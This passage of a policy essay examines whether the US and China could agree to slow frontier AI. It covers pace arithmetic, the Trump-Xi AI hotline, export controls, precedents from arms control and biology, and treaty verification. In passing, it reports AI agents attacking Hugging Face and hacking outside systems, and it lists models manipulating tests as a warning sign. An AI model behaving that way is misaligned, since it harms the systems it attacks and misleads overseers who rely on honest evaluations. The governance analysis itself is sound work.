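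The remaining charge is that leaders want to freeze the field while they are ahead. Suppose a freeze gave the leader 9 and its rival 3, instead of 6 each. The leader would then prefer the freeze to racing alone whenever p was above 0.05, but the rival would prefer it only if p was above 0.35. A leader's support for a freeze is therefore poor evidence that it thinks AI is very dangerous. Support from companies that are behind is better evidence. Karpf describes Anthropic as winning, and by that account all three rivals who endorsed the essay were behind. But they are still far ahead of any newcomer, and might all gain from a rule that kept newcomers out.

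Who benefits from a limit depends on how it is designed. The leader would keep its advantage if every company had to stop improving its models, but the others could catch up if only models that advance the frontier had to wait, as under Anthropic's 14-day rule. Weaker American companies should find that kind of rule more acceptable, but it would also let Chinese companies catch up. Amodei therefore thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months.

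## Getting rival states to agree

Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead follows from arithmetic. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and halve their pace, while the Chinese companies continue at full speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after a year. By then the Americans have made six months of progress instead of twelve, a delay of six months. If they had stopped completely, China would have caught up after six months, and the delay would have been the same.

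The result changes if Chinese companies slow down too, even slightly. If the lead is L months, and American and Chinese companies move at fractions s and c of their earlier pace, then

months until China catches up = L / (c − s)

delay to American progress by then = L × (1 − s) / (c − s)

The table assumes a six-month lead.

| American pace | China catches up, at full pace | Delay gained | China catches up, at 80% of its pace | Delay gained |
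|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | After 6 months | 6 months | After 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Half | After 12 months | 6 months | After 20 months | 10 months |
| Three-quarters | After 24 months | 6 months | After 10 years | 30 months |

China might well slow down if the United States did, because its companies learn from American models and would have less to learn if those models stopped improving. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training new models on their outputs. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

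The essay *America First* asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. The table suggests it could for a while, if it slowed gently and Chinese companies depended heavily on American work. Nobody knows how heavily they depend on it, and they might get better at original research once they had less to copy. But halting alone gains less than eight months even in the more favourable case, while MIRI expects to need decades.

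### What Americans are asking for

The Trump administration has shown little interest in slowing down. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads the AI talks with China, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump said a few days later that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that Bessent's argument depends on China refusing, so a Chinese offer to pause might change the American position, or might show that the argument was never the real reason for it.

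American officials had narrower goals for the talks. They hoped to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. They also suggested that laboratories in both countries could police themselves and share information about such attacks.

Amodei has gone further, though his two most recent statements look contradictory. On 30 November he called pausing infeasible and undesirable, but on 6 December he wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the pause would also have to be verifiable. Amodei put the chances of China joining at "very low", but added that "we should try".

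A pause that China joined would remove his objection that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. It would still delay the benefits of AI, but he now seems more willing to accept that delay in exchange for time to work on safety. His opinion of the odds has hardly changed.

According to Reuters, he thinks a slowdown is more likely without a joint pause. Democracies would adopt controls, including security and export measures that constrain China, and the Chinese government would limit its own AI because the technology might threaten the Communist Party. Nobody would have to sign a treaty or admit foreign inspectors. But neither side would have any obligation to the other, and the Chinese government could speed up again once it felt sure it could control its own models.

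### What Chinese officials and scholars are asking for

Chinese officials read Amodei's September essay mainly as a plan to hold their country back. In it, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger. He asked the US government not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

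ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

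The *Global Times* also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A state newspaper chose these researchers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese experts generally think, but Xiang's objection is fair.

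In June, after Anthropic first proposed an option to pause, five scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that no major state will voluntarily limit its capabilities, and that a pause agreed only by companies could become a tool in the rivalry between states. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), notes that the proposal appeared three days after the company filed confidentially to go public.

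They also doubt Anthropic's neutrality. The company forbids using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, rules that mainly protect people in the United States. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other technology companies to put AI on its classified networks. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether an American pause would cover any of this work, and how Chinese inspectors would check.

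In 2026 the Chinese government launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi Jinping has called for a framework for governing AI among the countries of the Global South. At the launch, Xi mostly promoted open AI, but he also said that people must keep AI "always under human control". The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI's risks.

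In late August a post from the state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions for talks with the United States, which many observers took as a signal from the government:

1. Both sides should separate "a genuine security threat" from ordinary competition over technology.
2. The United States should first prove that any rules bind its own companies, for example by investigating them and requiring outside audits.

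The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, thinks the United States already meets most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its best models, so the company withdrew them for all users for weeks. That order is strong evidence that the US government can restrain a leading company quickly. But the federal system for approving new models is secret, so Chinese officials cannot tell what it requires.

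The first condition is harder to meet because many abilities are both commercially valuable and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its products or help a spy break into them. American officials could call a cheap Chinese model with this ability a security threat, and Chinese officials could call that complaint protectionism.

The two governments may still fear some of the same things. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and that an AI causing chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party probably expects such an AI to come from an American company rushing to satisfy investors rather than from a Chinese one. That would give China a selfish reason to want American restraint, but a weaker reason to restrain its own research.

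### What Trump and Xi agreed

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi began a state visit to Washington a few days later.

According to the White House account quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and promised another exchange by November. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the name "AI Dialogue". The Express Tribune's *China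 says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports a warm response from Beijing.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that regular contact between officials and militaries could make relations more durable than friendship between two leaders (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The governments also planned to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

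On 10 November, before travelling to Shenzhen for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and to keep humans in command of the technology. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI down.

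The hotline could keep an AI accident from being mistaken for a deliberate attack. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese power stations, a quick call might persuade Chinese generals that nobody in Washington had ordered it. But EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, a week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed what its best models could do. Even if the hotline worked perfectly, it would only inform each side about accidents, and both could keep racing to develop AI.

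### Export controls as leverage and as an insult

Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls". The central disagreement about a deal is probably whether anyone can do both.

Supporters think the controls make restraint possible. Anthropic credits them, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' large lead in compute. By the arithmetic above, each extra month of lead allows at least one more month of delay, and controls that cut China's pace to 80% would let a gentle American slowdown last for years. Supporters also see the controls as leverage, because China has more reason to accept limits if it is short of chips and expects to fall behind.

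Critics reply that the controls make cooperation pointless for China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to frontier compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the contest over the technology has delayed an international framework for safe AI. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) he asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone assumes Americans would still control AI powerful enough to provide it.

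The chip controls can slow China in any case, but they give the United States leverage only if it is willing to relax them. If it would keep them even after China accepted limits, agreeing would not get China more chips. The Chinese critics of Amodei's plan are right on this point, since he asks China to cooperate without offering what it most obviously wants.

Relaxing the controls also has drawbacks. China would keep the chips if a deal collapsed, and allied countries that gave up sales may stop enforcing their own controls once they expect Washington to trade the controls away. One compromise would be to sell chips only to Chinese data centres that accept inspectors. China would get more compute for hospitals and ordinary business, and the inspectors would know where those chips were, whereas chips that China makes for itself because it can't buy any will be harder to track.

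Agreement also depends on the kind of limit. China would probably refuse a freeze on capabilities because it would lock in the American lead. MIRI's proposed cap on training compute would be the same for both countries, so a large stock of chips would be much less useful for getting ahead. The United States would give up an advantage without transferring any chips, which should make the cap easier for China to accept but would make it harder for Washington to accept.

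### Who has to take part

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that the Huawei site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

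This gap is too small to leave China out of a halt. Epoch puts Colossus 2's power at 946 megawatts, enough to run about 680,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, and newer chips do more work with the same power. So 7% of its capacity is at least 47,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months, more than most of 2026's Claude models needed. China's chip shortage probably matters more for research, where companies have to run many experiments at once. That may be why its models are behind, but not far behind.

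Open-weight models spread the problem to other countries. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run or modify the model, and the company can't take it back. Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights. After Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, released Kimi K3 in July, the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but held off when American technology companies objected. It also exempted these models from its secret approval system, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

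The Record reported in November that the Republican chairs of two House committees had called American companies' use of Chinese models a security risk. The chairs named Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies using these models, which are cheap and easy to customise.

A treaty that stopped new training would therefore leave capable models with anyone who had already downloaded them. To keep more capable ones from spreading, it would also have to restrict publication, but openness is central to China's AI strategy. Some experts took Xi's remarks about human control as a hint that China might restrict releases if they caused security problems. If China did not, a pause in the two countries' laboratories could still slow the development of more capable models, but the treaty would do little to stop people elsewhere from modifying the latest published model.

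Few countries besides the United States and China have companies near the frontier, but several could help or spoil an agreement through hardware. Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off chips and chipmaking machines to a country that broke the rules, or keep selling to one that had refused to sign. A country with cheap electricity could rent data centres to foreign developers who wanted to escape the limits. The United States and China could start an agreement alone, but developers would get around it with hardware from these countries unless they joined within a few years.

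### Building confidence in stages

The most cautious way to reach an agreement is to begin with steps that cost almost nothing. Before the September summit, Center for American Progress proposed five:

1. Set up an emergency line for urgent safety concerns.
2. Define a "genuine security threat", starting narrowly.
3. Create a working group on pacing and fix its next meeting.
4. Declare that both countries should publish their research on controlling AI.
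5. Have Trump and Xi jointly state their concern about losing control of it.

The summit achieved the first step and part of the third, since the two countries now have a continuing dialogue, though not about pacing. The other steps would help even without a treaty. The Center for American Progress argues that publishing safety research might benefit the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the results to make their models safer. Helen Toner, who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests influencing China by honestly showing what American researchers have seen, including evidence from July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

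*America First Meets Safety First* is optimistic about this approach for a different reason. It argues that Trump's preference for bilateral deals may create openings with China, even though most people see US-China competition as zero-sum.

Negotiations are too slow for the pace of AI progress. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, agreed on the hotline in September and scheduled the next talks for November. If METR's trend held over those six months, the length of tasks AI can complete grew about threefold.

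### Agreeing on when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the U.S. and China set aside the question of how fast AI should move. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she suggests they agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must slow or stop when one appears, so that they would act before a model reached a dangerous ability. The signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber abilities, or unusual growth in compute.

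Wagman thinks this needs no trust or shared values, because neither government gains from losing control of AI. They would only need to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that complying was the better choice. Her plan fits the first Chinese condition well, since a list of warning signs defines a genuine threat. It also requires little at first, so a government that doubts the danger can sign in the belief that the restrictions will never take effect.

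That belief might not last long, because METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Hostile governments would also find it much easier to dispute how much AI has sped up research than to dispute a count of chips. Even from inside the company, METR could estimate the speedup only roughly.

The agreement would also have to say which countries must stop when warning signs appear. The signs will probably appear first in the United States. If only the country where they appear has to stop, China can catch up, and American negotiators will object. If both have to stop, China stays behind. A possible compromise is to let the country that is behind continue until it reaches the same warning sign, but only if the leader can check its progress. The leader would still lose its advantage, but no faster than it expected.

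### Starting with two powers, or waiting for a crisis

Two governments can agree on a text far more easily than 190 can, which is a reason to start with the United States and China, as MIRI's draft treaty does. They have jurisdiction over nearly all the companies that matter, and could then press other countries to join by allowing chip sales only to those that accept inspections.

Such a treaty would clash with China's claim to champion countries that the United States leaves out. Xi would find it awkward to promise the Global South a voice and then write the rules with Trump. Countries outside the deal might also see it as two rich powers protecting their lead. The founding members could partly answer that complaint by sharing medical AI and other permitted systems with every country that joined.

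A deal might also come suddenly, after an accident frightened both governments. Kennedy settled the Cuban missile crisis in thirteen days with about fifteen advisers, far less time than an arms treaty takes to negotiate. For AI, leaders could begin with an interim deal of perhaps three months, covering only the few data centres big enough to train the most dangerous models. Spies, satellites and hastily appointed inspectors would check compliance, because officials already trust those methods. Meanwhile, engineers would develop equipment to verify a lasting agreement.

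This could work within weeks, whereas staged talks might go on for years without success. But it depends on an accident that frightens both leaders without doing irreversible harm, and no accident so far has been serious enough. After their models hacked outside computer systems in July, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, strengthened their safeguards and largely resumed. Two months later, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline.

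Fear could also make agreement harder. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals, Xi might demand that the United States stop while China carried on, and generals on both sides might call the accident an attack. The leaders would have a better chance of agreeing if their officials had already written the terms of an interim deal, chosen the warning signs and decided which buildings the inspectors would visit first. Officials could start this work now without either country slowing its AI research.

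## What earlier restraints on research and weapons achieved

Officials drafting an interim deal could copy earlier agreements. Scientists have paused their own experiments, and governments have given up whole classes of weapons, some with inspections and some without. These cases give some idea of which methods work and how people get around them.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, combined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combined DNA back into *E. coli*, but another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns and Berg stopped. A year later, new methods made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked researchers to suspend three types of experiment with this "recombinant" DNA. Everyone complied,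 according to *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace's case study for MIRI.

Nobody inspected laboratories. The field was small, many of its most respected members had signed the request, and the pause was supposed to lead to a conference. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, as Greenfieldboyce (2025) recalls in *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*. They replaced the pause with guidelines that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments and ruled out the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the guidelines a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily. Compliance was good, but in 1977 a team in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had approved it.

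The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so Asilomar never tested whether scientists could contain a real one. Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat against a real danger, but is not sure the scientists would have closed a large area of research that looked moderately dangerous. Many wanted to return to their experiments and avoid government regulation. Alexander Capron, who attended, remembers that participants mostly talked about how exciting the work would be, according to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting "near-mythic" and argues that its real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. The scientists stopped for seven months, which is weak evidence that AI researchers would stop for decades.

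Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known something about his plans, but none had made them public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

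The scientists' norm failed to stop He Jiankui, but it probably made him an exception. A 2020 survey of 96 countries' policies found that 75 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none explicitly allowed them. China punished him, though it might have gained a lead by encouraging him. Commercial interest has since grown, and in 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced $30 million in funding for research on editing embryos.

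The call not to create mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave it up. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so perfect compliance so far proves little. The work was also much easier to give up than frontier AI would be, because few people had careers or money invested in it.

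### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme at about the same time. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research, and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Americans suspected the truth, but Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the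 institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Harack and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of inspectors. The great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, partly because they had nuclear weapons. Inspectors would also have needed to see inside the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets, because defensive and offensive research look so similar. AI companies and governments would object to this kind of access too.

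Each side distrusted the other. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have shown them they were wrong, though it is far from clear that the Soviet government would then have stopped its own programme.

### Treaties with inspectors

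The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Earlier nuclear treaties had relied on each side's own satellites and spies, but this one let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed and visit bases. Inspectors could also stay outside one former missile factory in each country for up to 13 years. According to Scher and colleagues, they could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not go inside the factory. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

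Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later alleged that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in about 2008. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Longer inspections might not have caught the missile, because its designer was in Yekaterinburg and the inspectors had been watching a factory in Votkinsk. Monitoring a declared site shows only what happens at that site, and this is also true of data centres.

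Nuclear safeguards cover far more countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues report that the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

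The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated mainly on nuclear material that countries had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly been working to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at a site they had regularly visited. In response, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work in countries that accept it. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where samples in 1992 indicated that the government had made more plutonium than it admitted. But other governments failed to stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the discovery.

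Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. Safeguards explain only part of this, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. Taiwan had a secret programme until 1988, when the United States made it stop after one of its senior scientists defected with the evidence.

Taiwan's nuclear inspections also offer a useful precedent for chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, because any plan to track chips must include Taiwan's TSMC, and China would object to Taiwan signing as a state.

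### The cases compared

| Restraint | What it limited | Who wanted it | How others checked | Known breaches | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Three types of experiment | Leading molecular biologists | No formal checks | None during the pause | A seven-month delay, then safety rules |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Many scientists and governments | Ethics boards, national law | He Jiankui's experiment | Kept the practice rare |
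| Mirror life, since 2024 | Creating mirror bacteria | Scientists, some of them in the field | No formal checks | None | Too early to judge |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Developing and stockpiling weapons | The US, Britain, the Soviet Union and others | National intelligence | A huge Soviet programme | A strong norm, but no halt in the Soviet Union |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | One class of missile | The US and the Soviet Union | Visits and factory monitoring until 2001 | A Russian cruise missile, which Russia denied | Removed 2,692 missiles |
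| Nuclear safeguards, since 1970 | Diverting civilian material to bombs | Nuclear powers and most other countries | Inspectors, cameras, seals and samples | Iraq, North Korea and others | Helped to keep the number of nuclear powers low |

Insiders mattered more in these cases than the formal checks suggest. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme and the Taiwanese nuclear programme, though He Jiankui's confidants kept quiet about his work on gene-edited babies. The defections support Scher's high ranking of whistleblowers, but Vladimir Pasechnik defected from the Soviet programme 14 years after the biological weapons treaty came into force, and an AI project could finish in far less time.

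### Is restraint common?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace argues that people often hold back valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics, and that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think. One of her examples is a vaccine for strep A, which American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Another is human cloning, which hasn't happened. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 *Wired* routinely told its readers that cloning people was the future and they should get used to it.

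The company Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, takes the opposite view in its blog post "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has studied three cases in detail:

- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Governments say they know too little about the risks, and opposition from most climate scientists has held back the research that would tell them.
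- **Nuclear power.** Some countries forgo billions or tens of billions of dollars a year by rejecting it. In the United States, safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards seldom allow such trials, and nobody ran one for a COVID vaccine until several vaccines already had approval.

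The group's summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, attributes restraint to social norms backed by regulation. It also notes that regulators are blamed more for approving something harmful than for blocking something good. Small scientific communities can have a lot of influence too. After one prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. So a norm that depends on a few respected people may collapse quickly if one of them abandons it.

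AI Impacts says the main weakness of its cases is that nobody could easily have captured the benefits. A cooler planet helps even countries that pay nothing for it, and Pfizer would not have earned trillions by finishing its vaccine a month earlier. The incentive to proceed may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. An AI company can charge for its product, so it has much more to lose by holding back.

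### Or does it hold only for things of little use?

Harack and colleagues describe a pessimistic reading of arms control history, in which governments have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. They think a more balanced reading would add that new technologies have sometimes made leaders seriously consider institutions that were unthinkable before. Grace includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on her list but adds that "maybe these just aren't useful".

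Several of the cases fit the pessimistic reading, because those restrained had an alternative. President Nixon reportedly said that if anyone used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". The INF Treaty left both sides with missiles on submarines and aircraft. Most parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos instead of editing them.

Other cases fit less well. Battleships were the main measure of naval power in 1922, when the United States and other countries agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty to scrap dozens of large warships. But their navies began competing to build cruisers instead, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. Nuclear weapons are extremely useful to a country that fears attack, yet most countries have none. A pessimist would answer that these countries had American protection instead.

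That answer shows that the rule is hard to prove wrong, because almost anything a country gives up will seem replaceable afterwards. Restraint can also be the reason something is of little use. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction, and with it the learning that cuts costs.

The evidence suggests that people have given up useful things for long periods when they could get much of the benefit another way, or when someone they depended on insisted that they do so. In medicine, narrow AI systems might substitute for general AI, which is a point in favour of redirecting research. It is harder to see what would replace a general AI that gave one country a lasting military advantage.

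Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that superintelligence would be useless even to its owner if it killed everyone. If governments believed that, they could accept a ban for the same reason they gave up germ weapons. But many governments expect to control superintelligence, so a ban would require them to give up what they see as the most useful technology ever invented.

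### How AI differs

The most obvious difference is money. Scher compares the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase them out, with Nvidia, which was worth $4 trillion in 2025. This exaggerates the gap because it compares a year's sales with the value of a whole company. Nvidia's sales were about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, or some 20 times the CFC market without adjusting for inflation. Opponents of an AI ban would still have much more money behind them, and chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, much sooner than a nuclear plant would.

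Lawful and forbidden uses are also harder to separate in AI. AI Impacts notes that anyone can see fairly early that a company is building a nuclear reactor, but a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* suggests that drug development is a closer parallel than nuclear power, because regulators control the research as well as the product. A company needs permission before it first gives a drug to people, long before it can sell it. But drug regulators can rely on companies to come to them because companies can't sell a drug without approval, whereas a secret AI project might never need to sell anything.

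Another difference is that AI is improving faster than those weapons did. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years to agree on the INF Treaty, and the missiles were about as dangerous at the end of the talks as at the start. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If bomb design had improved threefold a year, as MIRI assumes AI training does, about 100 grams would be enough after five years (25 / 3^5), and inspectors would have to account for amounts that small.

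Restraint on AI also has less room for failure. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a rule that prevents most plants from being built removes most of the danger, but a single superintelligence might be enough to cause a global catastrophe. AI Impacts concludes that restraint as successful as that on nuclear power could still be inadequate for AI.

The chip supply is AI's main advantage for restraint over the older cases. The Soviet biological programme needed fermenters and laboratories that many countries could build, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. In this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons, whose makers need plutonium or enriched uranium. Inspectors took decades to learn how to track those materials, and they started when few countries had them, whereas millions of AI chips are already in use.

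### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

We can't work out the odds of restraining AI by counting past successes, because of how researchers find their cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone gave up a valuable technology, then chooses promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it means every case on the list is at least a partial success.

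Suppose people have tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with 20. If historians remember half the successes and a tenth of the failures, their list will have ten successes and eight failures, a success rate of 56% instead of 20%. Such a list could also understate the success rate, because a technology that scientists quietly dropped early may leave no record, and nobody knows which error is larger.

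Even a fair sample of this size would be too small to estimate how often restraints succeed. If four out of six randomly chosen restraints had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 22% to 96%. The real cases are also not independent, since nuclear weapons made it easier to give up biological ones.

People also disagree about what counts as success. Asilomar succeeded if the aim was to make scientists pause, but it prevented no known disaster. Judgments can also change with time. A researcher listing cases in 1985 could easily have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although tens of thousands of Soviet scientists and technicians were violating it at the time.

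## Responding to violations

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union could veto any action on a complaint against it. An AI treaty could have the same weakness, because the countries most able to break it would probably also run it. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, sets out how members should respond to a suspected breach and lets them use force as a last resort.

### From a warning sign to a finding

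Suppose the treaty is in force, and Chinese analysts notice an undeclared building in Nevada that draws 14 megawatts day and night, about what 10,000 H100s need. The building probably has a legitimate use. If, say, one in 1,000 buildings of this size houses a forbidden project, and this pattern of power use appears at 90% of those buildings and 2% of the others, then only about 4% of the buildings with this pattern house a project. A second sign that was independent and equally reliable would raise the chance to about two in three. That is enough to justify an inspection, but hardly enough to justify an airstrike.

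China would send its concern to the United States, to the treaty's Executive Council and to the head of its technical body. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Scher and colleagues chose five because AI moves quickly, and they think even that may be too long. Within those five days, someone could use 10,000 H100s to exceed the treaty's training limit and carry the finished model out on a pocket-sized drive.

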